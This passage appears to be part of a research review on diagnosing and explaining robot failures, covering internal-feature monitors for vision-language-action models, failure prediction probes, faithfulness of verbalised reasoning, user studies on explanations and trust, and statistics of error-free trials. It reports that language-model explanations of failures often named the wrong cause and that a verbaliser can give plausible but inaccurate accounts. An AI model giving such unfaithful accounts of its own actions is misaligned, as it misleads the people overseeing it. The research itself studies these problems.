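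The controller raised false alarms when somebody changed the goal. Baioumy and colleagues showed that, for reaching arms, the standard controller's belief is a compromise between the sensor reading and the goal. With equal variances and a believed speed of zero, moving the goal 0.4 radians away shifts the belief by 0.2 radians. The sensor's prediction error then jumps from zero to 0.2 even though the sensor is healthy.

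One fix is the unbiased controller, in which the goal does not affect the belief. *Fault-tolerant Control of Robot Manipulators with Sensory Faults using Unbiased Active Inference* reports that this also makes it easier to define thresholds with a known probability of false alarms. The tests again used a simulated arm with two joints.

Another repair is to remove the threshold. In *Towards Stochastic Fault-tolerant Control using Precision Learning and Active Inference*, Baioumy, Pezzato and colleagues (2021) have the robot learn each sensor's precision, the inverse of its variance, as it works. In the simplest case, minimising free energy sets a sensor's variance to its average squared error. If two sensors have typical errors of 0.1, each has a precision of 100 and half the weight. If one sensor's errors grow to 1, its precision falls to 1 and its weight to about 1%. Because the weight falls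 gradually, a brief disturbance need not exclude a working sensor, but a faulty sensor keeps influencing the arm for a while.

The learned precision could also support a graded explanation, such as "I am relying less on my camera". Baioumy and colleagues treat it as the sensor's health. This goes a little too far, because a healthy camera would also lose precision in poor light. Neither repair identifies the physical cause, such as a smeared lens or a loose bracket.

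### Replaying the event in a simulator

Some faults come from something the robot never perceived. Marfil and colleagues give the example of a robot that follows a person while carrying a box on a tray. The robot tilts when it hits a pothole it had not seen, and the box falls. A motion sensor detects the tilt, and a camera detects the fall.

They develop an earlier suggestion by Bustos, Marfil and others that a robot should carry an internal simulator. During normal work, the simulator runs in step with the robot and predicts what its sensors should register. It contains no pothole, so its predictions suddenly differ from the real readings. The robot then uses the simulator to look for the cause:

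1. It converts the data about the anomaly into a formal description.
2. It searches for possible causes, for instance in its stored knowledge or by asking a language model.
3. It turns each possible cause into a starting state for the simulator, such as a floor with a hole in it.
4. It replays the event from each starting state, and may vary details such as the hole's position, width and depth.
5. It compares the simulated readings with the recorded ones and checks that their timing roughly matches.
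6. It selects the best hypothesis and converts it back into a formal description, which it can add to its knowledge and put into words.

The robot uses replay to search for a hidden cause that reproduces what happened, whereas Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro search for a setup that would have succeeded. Finding the hidden cause is the first step of a full counterfactual calculation. With the pothole in the simulator, the robot could then test whether the box would have stayed on the tray at half the speed.

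The robot should not choose a cause only by how well simulated readings match the real ones. In the corridor, a dirty lens fits a "blocked" reading perfectly, while a clean camera facing a clear corridor produces one only a tenth of the time. The dirty lens is the better match, but after the scanner's reading, an ordinary error by a clean camera was almost twice as probable. Varying a hypothesis's details makes this problem worse, because a wrong cause with enough adjustable details can match almost any recording. The robot therefore needs to know how common each cause is, or to go back and look at the floor.

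Marfil and colleagues call the pothole case an imagined scenario and report no robot that completes all six steps. They think one of the hardest problems is converting between the numbers used in a simulation and the symbols in which the robot stores its knowledge, fast enough for the robot to do it while working.

Parts of the procedure already exist. The system in *Imagination-enabled Robot Perception* (2020) builds a simulated scene from models of the objects it has tentatively detected, then compares a virtual camera's image of that scene with the real image. If the two differ, it treats its estimate of the object as too imprecise. *Open, Reproducible and Trustworthy Robot-Based Experiments with Virtual Labs* (2025) describes a simulated copy of a robot's surroundings that reproduces the robot's movements in real time. The system combines physics with common-sense rules, such as that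 a container must be open before pouring, and records its predictions and causal explanations.

### Diagnosing a learned policy from its features

For a VLA model, the deviation may be inside the network. If a gripper closes short of a bowl, an observer can't tell whether the model misjudged the bowl's position or decided to close too early. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, built a system called MIND to distinguish such cases. It works in five stages:

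1. A sparse autoencoder turns the model's activations into features.
2. A fixed rule names features from a prepared list of concepts. Some concepts describe the state, such as "bowl grasped", and others a decision, such as "gripper closing next". The concept must be true at least 90% of the times the feature fires, and the name must pass the same test on new attempts.
3. While the robot works, a monitor tracks whether each named feature is on, how much it has been on over the last 4, 16 and 64 frames, and how often it switches.
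4. A linear formula combines these numbers into a failure score. The monitor raises an alarm if the score stays above a threshold for three frames.
5. A language model writes a short note about the failure. It receives the instruction, the record of named features, the step at which the alarm went off and the concepts that contributed most to it, but no images.

Because the score is linear, the monitor can divide it exactly among the concepts. A feature's contribution is its weight multiplied by its difference from the average in successful attempts. Suppose "bowl grasped" is normally on in 60% of recent frames, has not been on in this attempt, and has a weight of −2. It adds −2 × (0 − 0.6) = 1.2 to the score. These contributions explain exactly what raised the alarm, but not necessarily what caused the failure. A missing grasp that raises the score may have caused the failure or resulted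 from an earlier mistake.

In one of OpenVLA's failures, the alarm came 32 steps after the attempt went wrong. The decision to close the gripper accounted for 30% of the evidence, and no feature for a grasped bowl had activated. According to the note, the policy had repeatedly decided to close the gripper without a lasting sign that it had closed.

Ahmed and colleagues dispute Swann and colleagues' conclusion that most features in VLA models are tied to particular scenes. They attribute that result to Swann and colleagues' method, which averaged all the tokens in a frame before training the autoencoder. With their own method, Ahmed and colleagues named thousands of features in π0.5. In OpenVLA, however, at most 59 of 16,384 features kept their names when the starting positions changed, a share no larger than that of the general features Swann and colleagues found.

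MIND detects failures well in simulation. On π0.5, it caught 99% of failures and raised false alarms in 3% of successful attempts, while a comparable monitor using all the activations caught 95% and raised false alarms in 6%. The two performed about equally well on OpenVLA. Naming the inputs therefore made detection little or no worse.

The notes were much less accurate about what had gone wrong. The table compares the type of failure given in the notes with labels from the simulator or, for the physical robot, from its sensors and camera. The last column shows how well a simple fixed rule did with the same record.

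| Robot and tasks | Failures scored | Note correct | Fixed rule correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA, spatial tasks | 19 | 2 | 4 |
| OpenVLA, object tasks | 14 | 9 | 9 |
| OpenVLA, goal tasks | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| Physical robot, pot and lid | 8 | 3 | 4 |

Across the three sets of OpenVLA tasks, the notes were right for 15 of 48 failures. On π0.5 in simulation, the notes were right for 33% of failures and the rule was right for 36%. Yet 85% to 89% of the language model's answers about OpenVLA's grasping, holding, placing and movement matched the record. The language model mostly reported the record accurately, but the record did not contain the answer.

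The physical robot, an arm with a six-joint hand running π0.5, had to put a pot on a stove and then a lid on the pot. It failed 11 of 19 attempts, always at the lid step. The best version of the monitor caught 8 of the 11 failures, typically two seconds before the operator stopped the arm, and raised one false alarm in the eight successes. In a second task, stacking cups, the best version caught 8 of 14 failures, also with one false alarm. The best version was different for each task, and choosing it from several inflates the results. The main version did not do reliably better than chance on either task.

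The researchers attribute this to the operator quickly ending failing attempts, which left only 9% to 14% of the frames showing a failure, compared with about 65% for OpenVLA. When they cut the OpenVLA data to the same small number of attempts, detection there remained good, which supports their explanation.

With the lid, the main error in the notes was confusing a failure to grasp it with a failure to place it, because features for holding the lid fired briefly when the hand had not grasped it. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that MIND needs concepts for more phases of a task. More concepts would help with failures the present list cannot distinguish, but features that fire at the wrong time are a different problem. With the cups, the language model named the right failure in 4 of 10 cases but labelled only one or two of the eight successes as normal, so a user would often have read about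 a failure that never happened.

It is also hard to interpret the absence of a feature from the record. A feature can be named after a concept even if it fires in only 5% of the frames where the concept is true. When a concept's features stay off, MIND reports that the policy did not represent the concept, but on the physical robot, linear probes could read every concept from the activations. For a grasp, it would be safer to report that no feature named after it came on.

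### Warning before the failure

A diagnosis is most useful while there is still time to act on it. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to recognise activations that precede a failure. The probe carries information from one step to the next, and it outputs a failure score and a guess at which of ten types of failure is coming.

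For each failed attempt, the researchers trained the probe only on the steps before the mistake became apparent. They reasoned that later steps would teach it what a failed attempt looks like rather than what leads to one. On their largest set of simulated tasks, the probe detected fewer failures early when they also trained it on the later steps.

They compared it with SAFE-LSTM, an earlier detector that also reads activations. The table shows the share of failures caught in time, averaged over permitted false-alarm rates from 0% to 40%. Guessing would score about 20% at best.

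| Tasks absent from training | New probe | SAFE-LSTM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New tasks | 40.2% | 40.4% |
| New combinations of familiar elements | 47.0% | 41.2% |
| New skills | 39.0% | 30.1% |
| New tasks on a real robot | 25.8% | 25.1% |

The new probe's advantage grows as the tasks become less familiar, but on the real robot neither detector is much better than guessing.

The method's other contribution is how it sets its threshold. The user chooses a maximum false-alarm rate and a minimum early-detection rate. Using attempts kept out of training, the program looks for a threshold that meets both with 90% confidence, and returns none if it can't find one. It found none in 4 to 7 of 14 experiments, depending on the target. When it did find one, new attempts at familiar tasks met both requirements. On unfamiliar tasks, the false-alarm requirement was met in only 40% to 86% of cases and the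 detection requirement in 57% to 90%, because the guarantee assumes that new attempts resemble those used to set the threshold.

Having both rates also makes it possible to work out what an alarm means. Suppose a robot fails one attempt in five, and its monitor catches 60% of failures and raises a false alarm in 10% of successes. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an alarm signals a real failure is:

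(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.12 / 0.20 = 0.60

A monitor with a guarantee only on false alarms cannot provide this figure, since it might be missing almost every failure.

The predicted type of failure is less informative than a cause would be. Another AI model, Gemini, assigned the types from videos of the attempts, so "grasping failure" describes what a viewer would see. That failure could result from a misjudged position, a premature decision or a slippery object. The probe's first guess was much better than always naming the most common type on familiar tasks, but only 8% better in relative terms on new real-robot tasks.

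Podolinsky and colleagues also show a few attempts in which an alarm paused the robot and a correction then allowed it to succeed. In one, the gripper was about to miss a mushroom, so the system turned the wrist camera towards the mushroom, and the robot then picked it up. They present these as demonstrations and have not measured how often such corrections work. A larger trial could measure this and also test the diagnoses, by comparing corrections matched to the predicted type of failure with corrections chosen at random.

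*Interpretable Signals Reveal Failure-Relevant Representations in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Yang and Mokalla, ICML 2026) compared how well several internal signals in π0.5 predict failure. The strongest was how confidently a probe could read the direction of the next movement. Where the model directed its attention in the image also helped to predict failure, while probes for the state of the gripper were weaker. Probes trained on random labels did less well, so the signal depends on the probe having learned real movement directions. The model may fail when it has not settled on where to move, though the unclear direction could equally be a symptom of an unfamiliar scene.

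### A written record or the policy's own words

MIND's notes come from outside the policy, but a policy's own reasoning can also be put into words. *Fast-ThinkAct* (Huang, Man and colleagues, 2026) does this for a VLA model that reasons in six vectors instead of text. Earlier reasoning VLA models wrote about 250 tokens before acting, which could take several seconds. Fast-ThinkAct cuts the delay by up to 89.3% compared with an earlier reasoning model.

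A separate small language model, the verbaliser, learns to translate the six vectors into sentences. During training, the policy learns to produce vectors from which the verbaliser is more likely to generate good reasoning than bad. After the six vectors, the policy adds five more tokens that mark out a path for the hand, and a network that generates movements uses the internal data for those tokens. The robot can work without the verbaliser after training.

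The sentences therefore cannot cause the movement, but they could still be accurate if the six vectors, which come before the path tokens, also shape the movement. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the verbaliser sometimes produces plausible but inaccurate descriptions, and note that this does not affect the robot's actions. That is reassuring for safety but is a weakness for explanation, because the robot would act the same way whether its account was true or made up.

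Fast-ThinkAct also did well on a test of explaining failures, beating the next best model by 16.4 points on videos of real robots. This ability could help an engineer, but the videos showed other robots' mistakes, so the result is not evidence that the model can explain why its own attempt failed.

MIND's notes have an advantage here because a program checks each one against the record and replaces any that do not match with fixed sentences. The verbaliser has no comparable list of facts to check against, but it is not restricted to a prepared list of concepts.

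Either account is faithful only if its words match the internal state and that state produced the action. MIND has reasonable evidence for the first condition and partial evidence for the second. Ahmed and colleagues fixed single features of OpenVLA at a high value while the robot worked in simulation. For 12 of 14 movements, the share of steps in the named direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92%, and random changes of the same size had little effect. The 14 movements did not include the decision to close the gripper, which is the cause given in several of the notes.

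In the same test on π0.5, strengthening the feature named for movement in one direction reduced movement in that direction from 36% of steps to 6%. The researchers argue that the name still identifies the quantity through which the policy acts. But a note that cites this feature as a decision to move that way would rely on a correlation, since the feature pushes the arm in the opposite direction.

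A stronger test would be to create failures with known causes. An engineer could make the model close the gripper too early in some attempts and shift the camera in others, then check whether the notes distinguish the two. If a note attributes a failure to an early decision to close, suppressing the corresponding feature until the hand reaches the bowl should make the attempt succeed more often than suppressing a random feature of the same strength.

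For Fast-ThinkAct, the engineer could replace the six vectors with those from a scene in which the robot should reach for a different object. If the verbalised plan and the movement both switch to that object, they share a source. If only the verbalised plan changes, it does not describe what controls the arm. Huang and colleagues report that training the vectors to be verbalisable raised the model's average score on reasoning tests from 48.5 to 52.8, but they do not report swapping the vectors this way.

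## What users learn from explanations and from seeing the architecture

An explanation can give the true cause of a robot's decision and still leave the user unable to do anything about it. Researchers can test whether an explanation helps by asking people to identify the cause of an error, predict what the robot will do next or complete a task with it. Many instead ask how much people trust or like the robot, which is easier to measure but is a different outcome. The trial with Pepper showed that a clearly worded explanation can also fail to help.

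### The smallest useful correction

A robot often puzzles people because their mental model differs from the model it plans with. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) treats explanation as a way to reconcile the two models. The robot looks for corrections to the user's model that would make its plan the best one in that model too. The smallest such set of corrections is called a minimally complete explanation.

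Suppose a building manager sees the delivery robot take the detour. The manager and the robot disagree on four points:

| | Manager's model | Robot's model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Corridor | Clear, 4 minutes | Blocked, 8 minutes including the way back |
| Detour | Door closed, 7 minutes | Door open, 6 minutes |
| Courtyard path | Gravel, 9 minutes | Paved, 5 minutes |
| Courtyard gate | Open | Locked |

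The robot could list all four differences, but most of them are irrelevant to the manager's question. If it mentioned only the open door, which is the difference that concerns its own route, the manager would compare 6 minutes with 4 and still think the robot had chosen badly. If it said only that the corridor is blocked, the manager would compare 8, 7 and 9 minutes and see that the detour is best, despite still having the wrong time for the detour.

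If the manager later hears that the courtyard path now takes 5 minutes, the detour will look like a mistake again. To prevent this, the robot can also mention the locked gate in its first explanation. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if no later correction can undo it.

Every correction has to agree with the robot's own model, which rules out the convenient falsehoods that Sakai and Nagai's definition of explanation allows. But the method moves the user towards the robot's model, which may be wrong. If the camera misread a clear corridor as blocked, the explanation would replace the manager's correct belief with a false one. The original method also works with facts, so the robot can't tell the manager how sure it is that the corridor is blocked. Chakraborti and colleagues mention that the user could reply and correct the robot, which seems essential when its camera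 is unreliable.

The method also assumes that the robot knows the user's model and that the user can plan as well as the robot can. The first assumption is harder to satisfy. Marfil and colleagues describe a system that infers a person's view of a shared task, compares it with the robot's and explains only when the two differ. Even when both models are known, several explanations may tie for the smallest, and *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that people value formally equivalent explanations differently.

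In a follow-up with the same main title, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested whether people explain plans this way themselves. They had 22 people each play a search-and-rescue robot and justify 12 routes to a teammate whose map showed rubble in the wrong places. The 12 people who could mark as many corrections as they liked mostly marked every difference. The 10 who were asked to use as little information as possible mostly gave minimally complete explanations, but this is weak evidence of a natural preference because they were partly following the instruction. Participants were more confident that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient, and many added written comments.

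### Teaching people how the robot works

Model reconciliation corrects a misunderstanding after it has caused confusion. Hindemith, Vollmer and colleagues (2020), in *Why robots should be technical*, tried to prevent misunderstandings by teaching people about the robot's architecture. Their robot learns the names of objects. It recognises each object by a printed marker, accepts only certain sentences, and runs on a state machine, a program that moves through a fixed set of steps.

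The analysis covered 122 people, whom the researchers had assigned at random to four groups in an online study:

- 24 saw only videos of the robot at work.
- 38 first watched an instruction video about its parts and what its software does with them. The wording was deliberately technical, so the microphone "processes speech input" and does not "hear".
- 29 saw a display of the robot's internal state alongside the videos. It showed which markers the robot had detected, which step it was on, and what it had heard, in green if it could interpret the sentence and red if not.
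- 31 had both the instruction video and the display.

The researchers then asked participants which components let the robot perceive or interact with its surroundings. On average, the group with both aids named 0.8 more of the four relevant components than the group with neither (p = 0.02, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the aids had no effect). The group with only the instruction video named 0.7 more than the group with neither, but this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold of p = 0.05. The four conditions account for about 10% of the variation in scores, calculated from the published test statistic. The clearest gain was for the microphone, while most people named the camera regardless of which aids they had seen.

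Users' knowledge of the robot's software did not improve. Hindemith and colleagues suspect that the instruction video gave users too much to take in, and that users remembered the hardware because the video covered it first.

Participants next watched three interactions that failed because of the user. In one, the user held the marker where the robot's camera could not see it. In another, the user said "It is a cup" when the robot accepted only "This is a cup". In the third, the user named the object before showing it. Across all three, the group with both aids explained more errors correctly than any other group (p < 0.005 for each comparison). Neither aid alone was reliably better than no aid, although the instruction video helped with the misplaced marker. The researchers report no standardised effect size for these comparisons.

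They also conclude that the display alone made two of the errors harder to explain, but their tests don't support this. The differences from the group with neither aid could easily be due to chance.

A likely reason the aids worked together is that a red speech bubble means little to someone who doesn't know that the robot accepts only fixed sentences. Someone who knows this still has to find out which sentence the robot rejected. Participants only watched videos, so the study doesn't show whether they could have avoided the errors themselves.

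### An architecture built for lay users

Few people could explain the error that involved the state machine. In their next study, *Improving HRI Through Robot Architecture Transparency* (2021), Hindemith, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues replaced the state machine with FAMILIAR, an architecture designed to be easy to follow. Its sensors report facts in everyday terms, such as whether a person is visible. Each behaviour has preconditions on those sensors, a list of behaviours that must finish first, and one action. Behaviours that serve the same goal form an interaction protocol, and the robot runs only one behaviour at a time. This design made the robot less capable, which the researchers accepted so that people could understand it.

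In an online simulation, 81 people had up to 30 minutes to teach a robot three areas of a flat. To teach each one, a user had to get the robot to follow them, lead it to the area, and tell it that they had arrived. Everyone first watched a video of about eight minutes on the architecture. Some then followed a tutorial to program the interaction in a visual editor, while the others watched a video of the finished protocol. In each group, some also saw a live display of sensor values and of which behaviours could run.

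| Group | People | Questions about behaviours answered correctly | Taught all three areas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither aid | 20 | 35% | 65% |
| Live display | 21 | 45% | 81% |
| Visual programming | 20 | 70% | 60% |
| Both | 20 | 58% | 60% |

Over the whole test, the group with neither aid averaged 39%, barely better than the 33% expected from guessing among three answers, and the group with both averaged 52%. The paper calls this difference significant, although its p-value is 0.058. There is stronger evidence for a difference between everyone who programmed and everyone who did not (p = 0.006), with a medium-sized effect of about 0.6 standard deviations. The live display did not measurably improve knowledge.

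Visual programming taught people about the robot but did not make them better at using it. Part of the reason may be that some people in the programming groups lost time by taking too long over the exercise or never finishing it. Of the 18 people who did not teach the robot even one area, 14 were in those groups. The live-display group did best, but it had only four more successes than the group with neither aid, a difference that could be due to chance.

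People who completed the task scored about half a standard deviation higher on a test of knowledge about the architecture (p = 0.03). Participants took the test after the task, so those who got the robot to work may have learned from doing so, and Hindemith and colleagues' conclusion that knowledge improves the interaction is too strong. Hindemith and colleagues point out that programming mainly taught people about behaviours, while success was also associated with knowing about preconditions and the order of events. An experiment that taught those two things directly could show whether knowing them improves the interaction.

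The ratings followed a different pattern from the results. People who had programmed the robot rated the system as less usable. Those who saw the robot as more human-like rated it as more usable but completed the task less often, though the paper gives the p-value for the lower completion rate as 0.016 in one place and 0.052 in another. Many of those who failed had talked to the robot as if it were a chatbot. In the 2020 study, people who explained all three errors likewise saw the robot as less human-like than people who explained none. Treating a robot as a person may mislead users, or people who understand it may stop seeing it as a person.

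### Explanations that help people fix a fault

A user facing a stalled robot needs to know what went wrong and what to do about it. Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, measured both. They showed 70 people without expertise a simulated robot that was supposed to carry objects from a dining table to a kitchen counter. Each participant diagnosed six failures without help and then 12 more, with one of four kinds of explanation or none. When an object was out of sight, the explanations were:

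- Failed action: the robot could not find the object.
- Failed action with context: it could not find the object because the object was hidden from view.
- Failed action with history: it finished scanning but could not find the object.
- All three: it finished scanning but could not find the object because the object was hidden from view.

Giving people context improved their ability to identify the cause significantly more than naming the failed action did. Whether people received context accounted for about 17% of the variation in improvement. People who received context also improved more at choosing a remedy than those who received no explanation. History helped too, though the evidence that it helped with remedies is weaker. The full version did best overall and was especially useful for internal faults that people could not see in the scene. With only 13 to 15 people in each group,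 the exact ranking is uncertain.

Das and colleagues then trained a neural network to write the full explanations from the robot's state. Ten trained versions of the network produced the right explanation 82% of the time, on average, in an office not used in training. In a second study, with 41 people, the researchers gave the best version's explanations to one of three groups. That group identified causes much better than the group with no explanation, and its scores did not differ significantly from those of people who read hand-written explanations. Its advantage over the no-explanation group in choosing remedies was less certain (p = 0.06). The researchers call the two kinds of explanation equally effective, but groups of 12 to 15 are too small to establish that. They also did not report separate results for cases where the network's explanation was wrong.

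### Before or after the failure

A robot that monitors its own assumptions can explain a problem before it fails. LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive or Proactive?*, added such monitors to the behaviour tree of a robot that puts screws into a tray. They showed 186 people three videos each, with a different failure and kind of explanation in each video. The basic robot announced only that it could not complete its task. The reactive robot failed, then named the action that had failed. The proactive robot said which assumption had been violated and what it would therefore be unable to do. The table shows how many people picked the right cause from a list.

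| Failure | Basic | Reactive | Proactive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The screw bin was empty | 24% | 38% | 63% |
| Someone moved the screw bin | 59% | 57% | 73% |
| The tray was out of reach | 33% | 39% | 81% |

Trust rose in the same order, from 3.66 to 4.08 to 4.47 on a seven-point scale, and so did perceived intelligence. LeMasurier and colleagues recommend proactive explanations, but the proactive robot differed from the reactive one in what it said as well as when it said it. Das and colleagues' results suggest that the reason itself accounts for much of the gain in understanding. Testing a robot that gave the same reason as the proactive one, but only after failing, would show how much the timing adds.

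### Explanations that make an action acceptable

When a robot works around a problem, its explanation has to justify the alternative it chose. In *REX*, Lee, Praveena and Mutlu (2024) gave 162 people written household scenarios. In one, a user asks the robot to put groceries on the kitchen counter, but someone else has told it to keep the counter clear, so it uses the table.

When the robot named only the type of conflict, 48% of responses called its solution appropriate. That share rose to 68% when it gave the reason for the conflict, and to 77% when it also justified its solution. Trust and satisfaction were also higher with the fuller explanations. The solution was the same each time, so the explanation changed how people judged it. Lee and colleagues did not test whether the explanations helped people predict the robot's behaviour, although some participants said they now knew how to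 word their next request.

Participants objected to some of the robot's actions even when it explained them well. When a robot could not walk the dogs and opened the back door to let them out instead, 65% of participants considered this inappropriate. In another scenario, the robot cleaned the counter instead of the table because it knew the user's routine. This explanation alarmed some people because it revealed that the robot had tracked them. In a follow-up with 24 people and a physical robot, most of those who faced a safety risk wanted the robot to stop rather than improvise.

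More recent studies have also focused on trust. In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a robot teammate declined to help immediately in a firefighting game with 38 players. Trust fell by a similar amount whether or not the robot explained its refusal, but recovered better over time when it did. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) reports that expressive behaviour after an error made people feel better about the interaction but only partly restored their belief in the robot's reliability. Neither result confirms or contradicts the findings on understanding. The earlier evidence reviewed in *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) is mixed, since some robots' explanations improved comprehension and others did not improve understanding or decisions.

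### Trust as a sense of control

Schoeller, Miller and colleagues (2021), in *Trust as Extended Control*, use active inference to propose that trust in a robot is a person's confidence in their predictions of how it will respond to them. When people move an arm, the brain predicts what they will see and feel, and if the prediction is right, they sense that they caused the movement. Schoeller and colleagues argue that the same process can extend to a machine. People who can reliably predict a robot's responses to them experience something like control over it, which the paper calls virtual control.

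The theory explains why people plan further ahead with a partner they trust. If a dispatcher is 95% sure of each of the delivery robot's responses, and the responses are independent, the chance of predicting five in a row is 0.95⁵, or 77%. At 70% sure, the chance is only 17%, so planning that far ahead makes little sense.

Schoeller and colleagues suggest several ways to measure trust in a robot, but they ran no experiment. Researchers could fit an active inference model to the choices a person makes with a robot, estimate the person's confidence in their beliefs, and compare the result with established trust questionnaires. This could also show whether trust depends on confidence about what the robot will do, what its signals mean or which plan to follow. Another possible measure is the N1, a brain response that occurs about a tenth of a second after a stimulus and is weaker for events that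 people cause or predict. They also propose boredom as a sign of relying on a robot too much and surprise as a sign of relying on it too little.

A correlation with questionnaires would be a fairly weak test. A robot that always drops parcels is perfectly predictable, but people would not trust it to carry one. The theory allows for this by requiring the predicted behaviour to be beneficial, so an experiment should vary predictability and benefit separately. It could compare two robots that succeed equally often, one by the same route each time and the other by different routes. If trust is a sense of control, people should trust the first robot more.

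### When the explanation is wrong

If trust follows people's confidence in their predictions, it can rise even when that confidence is mistaken. LeMasurier and colleagues' results hint at this. When the screw bin was empty, the reactive robot reported that it could not pick up a screw because it could not detect one. This was true, but 52% of the people who heard this concluded that the bin held screws the robot had failed to see. Only 5% of those who heard the basic message made that mistake, and their most common answer was "not sure".

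The reactive explanation led more people to the right answer, but it also led about half of them to the same wrong one. Across all three failures, people who heard reactive explanations were more confident in their diagnosis and trusted the robot more than those who heard the basic message. LeMasurier and colleagues do not report trust separately for the people who were misled, so the results only suggest a link between the mistake and the added trust.

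People may also defer to a robot no matter how openly it communicates. In *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), a healthcare robot in a family home contradicted what a person remembered. Participants tended to follow the robot's recommendation and most often assumed that the person had misremembered or overlooked something. They trusted the robot too much whether transparency about its performance was low or high.

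Language models make the problem more pressing because they can produce a convincing reason whether or not it is the real one. *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* (2025), a position paper rather than an experiment, warns that their explanations can mislead by inventing facts or misrepresenting the robot's reasoning. The risk is realistic, though, because MIND's written notes often named the wrong type of failure.

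None of these studies compared a correct explanation with an equally fluent wrong one. In a simple test, the delivery robot could take the detour because of a dirty lens, then tell some people that the lens was dirty, tell others that the corridor was blocked, and give the rest no reason. Researchers could record how much each group trusted the robot and how many people cleaned the lens, went to look at the corridor, or sent the next parcel the long way round.

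## Letting a robot err in testing while keeping it understandable and controllable

A study of that kind needs a robot that makes mistakes where people can watch. Testers elicit mistakes by giving the robot freedom, deciding which actions it may take, how long it may continue before someone stops it, and whether it may change its own behaviour in response to what happens. More freedom exposes more errors and provides data for learning and for causal models. However, a robot with more freedom can also break things or hurt people, and if it keeps adjusting itself, its users may no longer understand it.

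The delivery robot that learned from its log to avoid detours had too little freedom. A few detours in quiet hours would have corrected its model without doing harm. Driving straight on with a belief of 0.69 that the path is blocked would also produce data, but the robot could hit a trolley.

Testers often learn the most from the trials that are most likely to fail. If a trial fails with probability p, its outcome provides −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits of information on average. That is 0.08 bits when the chance of failure is 1%, and 1 bit when it is 50%. These figures are upper limits, because a tester learns less from a failure whose cause stays hidden.

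Restricting the robot makes it easier to understand and control, but limits what it can do and what testers can learn about it. Hindemith and colleagues accepted a less capable robot so that lay users could follow it. If a delivery robot stopped and called for help whenever its belief in a blockage was between 0.1 and 0.9, it would need help after every first "blocked" reading, and its testers would never find out what its planner does at a belief of 0.69.

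### What error-free trials prove

A robot that never fails in testing may still fail fairly often in use. Suppose it fails on a fraction p of its deliveries, and one delivery has no effect on the next. The probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the bounds for 20 and 50 trials, and the formula supplies the others.

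| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per 1,000 deliveries at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 13.9% | 139 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 58 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 30 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10 |

A robot that fails one delivery in ten will complete 20 deliveries without an error about 12% of the time. Twenty deliveries without an error are therefore poor evidence of safety if a failure could injure someone.

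The number of trials required also rises quickly with failures. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests learned controllers in simulation, reports that certifying a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence takes about 45 episodes if none fails and 77 if one does. Comparing two robots takes even more trials. According to *Physical AI*, telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials of each robot.

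All of this assumes independent trials, which robot tests often don't provide. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulated benchmark for factory robots, has them do many jobs in one run, with each job starting from the state the last one left. If 300 error-free jobs came from ten runs, and the jobs within a run tended to succeed or fail together, the evidence could be little stronger than that from ten trials, for which the bound is 26%. Similarly, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) points out that a claim about unseen objects depends on how many objects the testers tried, so 300 grasps of the same six mugs are weak evidence that a robot can grasp a seventh.

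The bound also covers only conditions like those in the test, and only the version of the robot that was tested. The delivery robot with the lunchtime rule could complete 300 morning trips perfectly without its testers discovering the rule. If the robot learns from its mistakes during the trials, the version that leaves the laboratory has been through fewer trials than the total. Testers who want both learning and a bound have to stop the learning at some point and start counting trials again.

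### Choosing the next conditions to test

Trials drawn at random from a robot's ordinary work are a slow way to find rare faults, though they work well for common ones. The delivery robot's lens is dirty on 5% of trips and the corridor is clear on 80%, so both conditions occur together on 4% of trips. Testers would need 74 random trips for a 95% chance of seeing that combination at least once.

If a diagnosis points to the lens, testers can smear it on purpose, leave the corridor clear and see the needless detour on the first trip. They can then try a thinner smear or a low sun to find when the detours start. An otherwise identical trip with a clean lens is worth the extra few minutes, because the diagnosis may be wrong, as MIND's written notes often were.

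Trials chosen this way no longer show how often the robot fails in normal use. With a clear corridor, the robot detours on every trip with a dirty lens and on 10% of trips with a clean one. If half the test trips had a dirty lens, testers would see detours on 55% of all test trips. To find the rate in normal use, they have to weight each condition's detour rate by how common that condition is, which gives 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 14.5%.

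### What the SO-101 trials exposed

Yu and Qiu (2026), in *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, let four learned policies fail on a real robot and recorded how they failed. The SO-101 is a cheap tabletop arm with loose joints, jittery movements and imperfect calibration. They treat these defects as a useful stress test because small errors build up on this arm, whereas a precise arm would absorb them. Three of the policies were vision-language-action models. The fourth, ACT, learns by imitating demonstrations and has no language pretraining.

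They trained each policy on 100 demonstrations per task, then ran 20 trials of each policy on each task, 320 in all. The last column shows how often a policy recovered from an error without help.

| Policy | Move a pen | Sort blocks by colour | Pack snacks in a box | Put a pen in a holder | Recoveries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACT | 75% | 0% | 10% | 50% | 2 of 31 |
| SmolVLA | 70% | 5% | 10% | 45% | 1 of 31 |
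| Wall-X | 95% | 0% | 30% | 80% | 8 of 39 |
| π0.5 | 95% | 10% | 55% | 65% | 8 of 26 |

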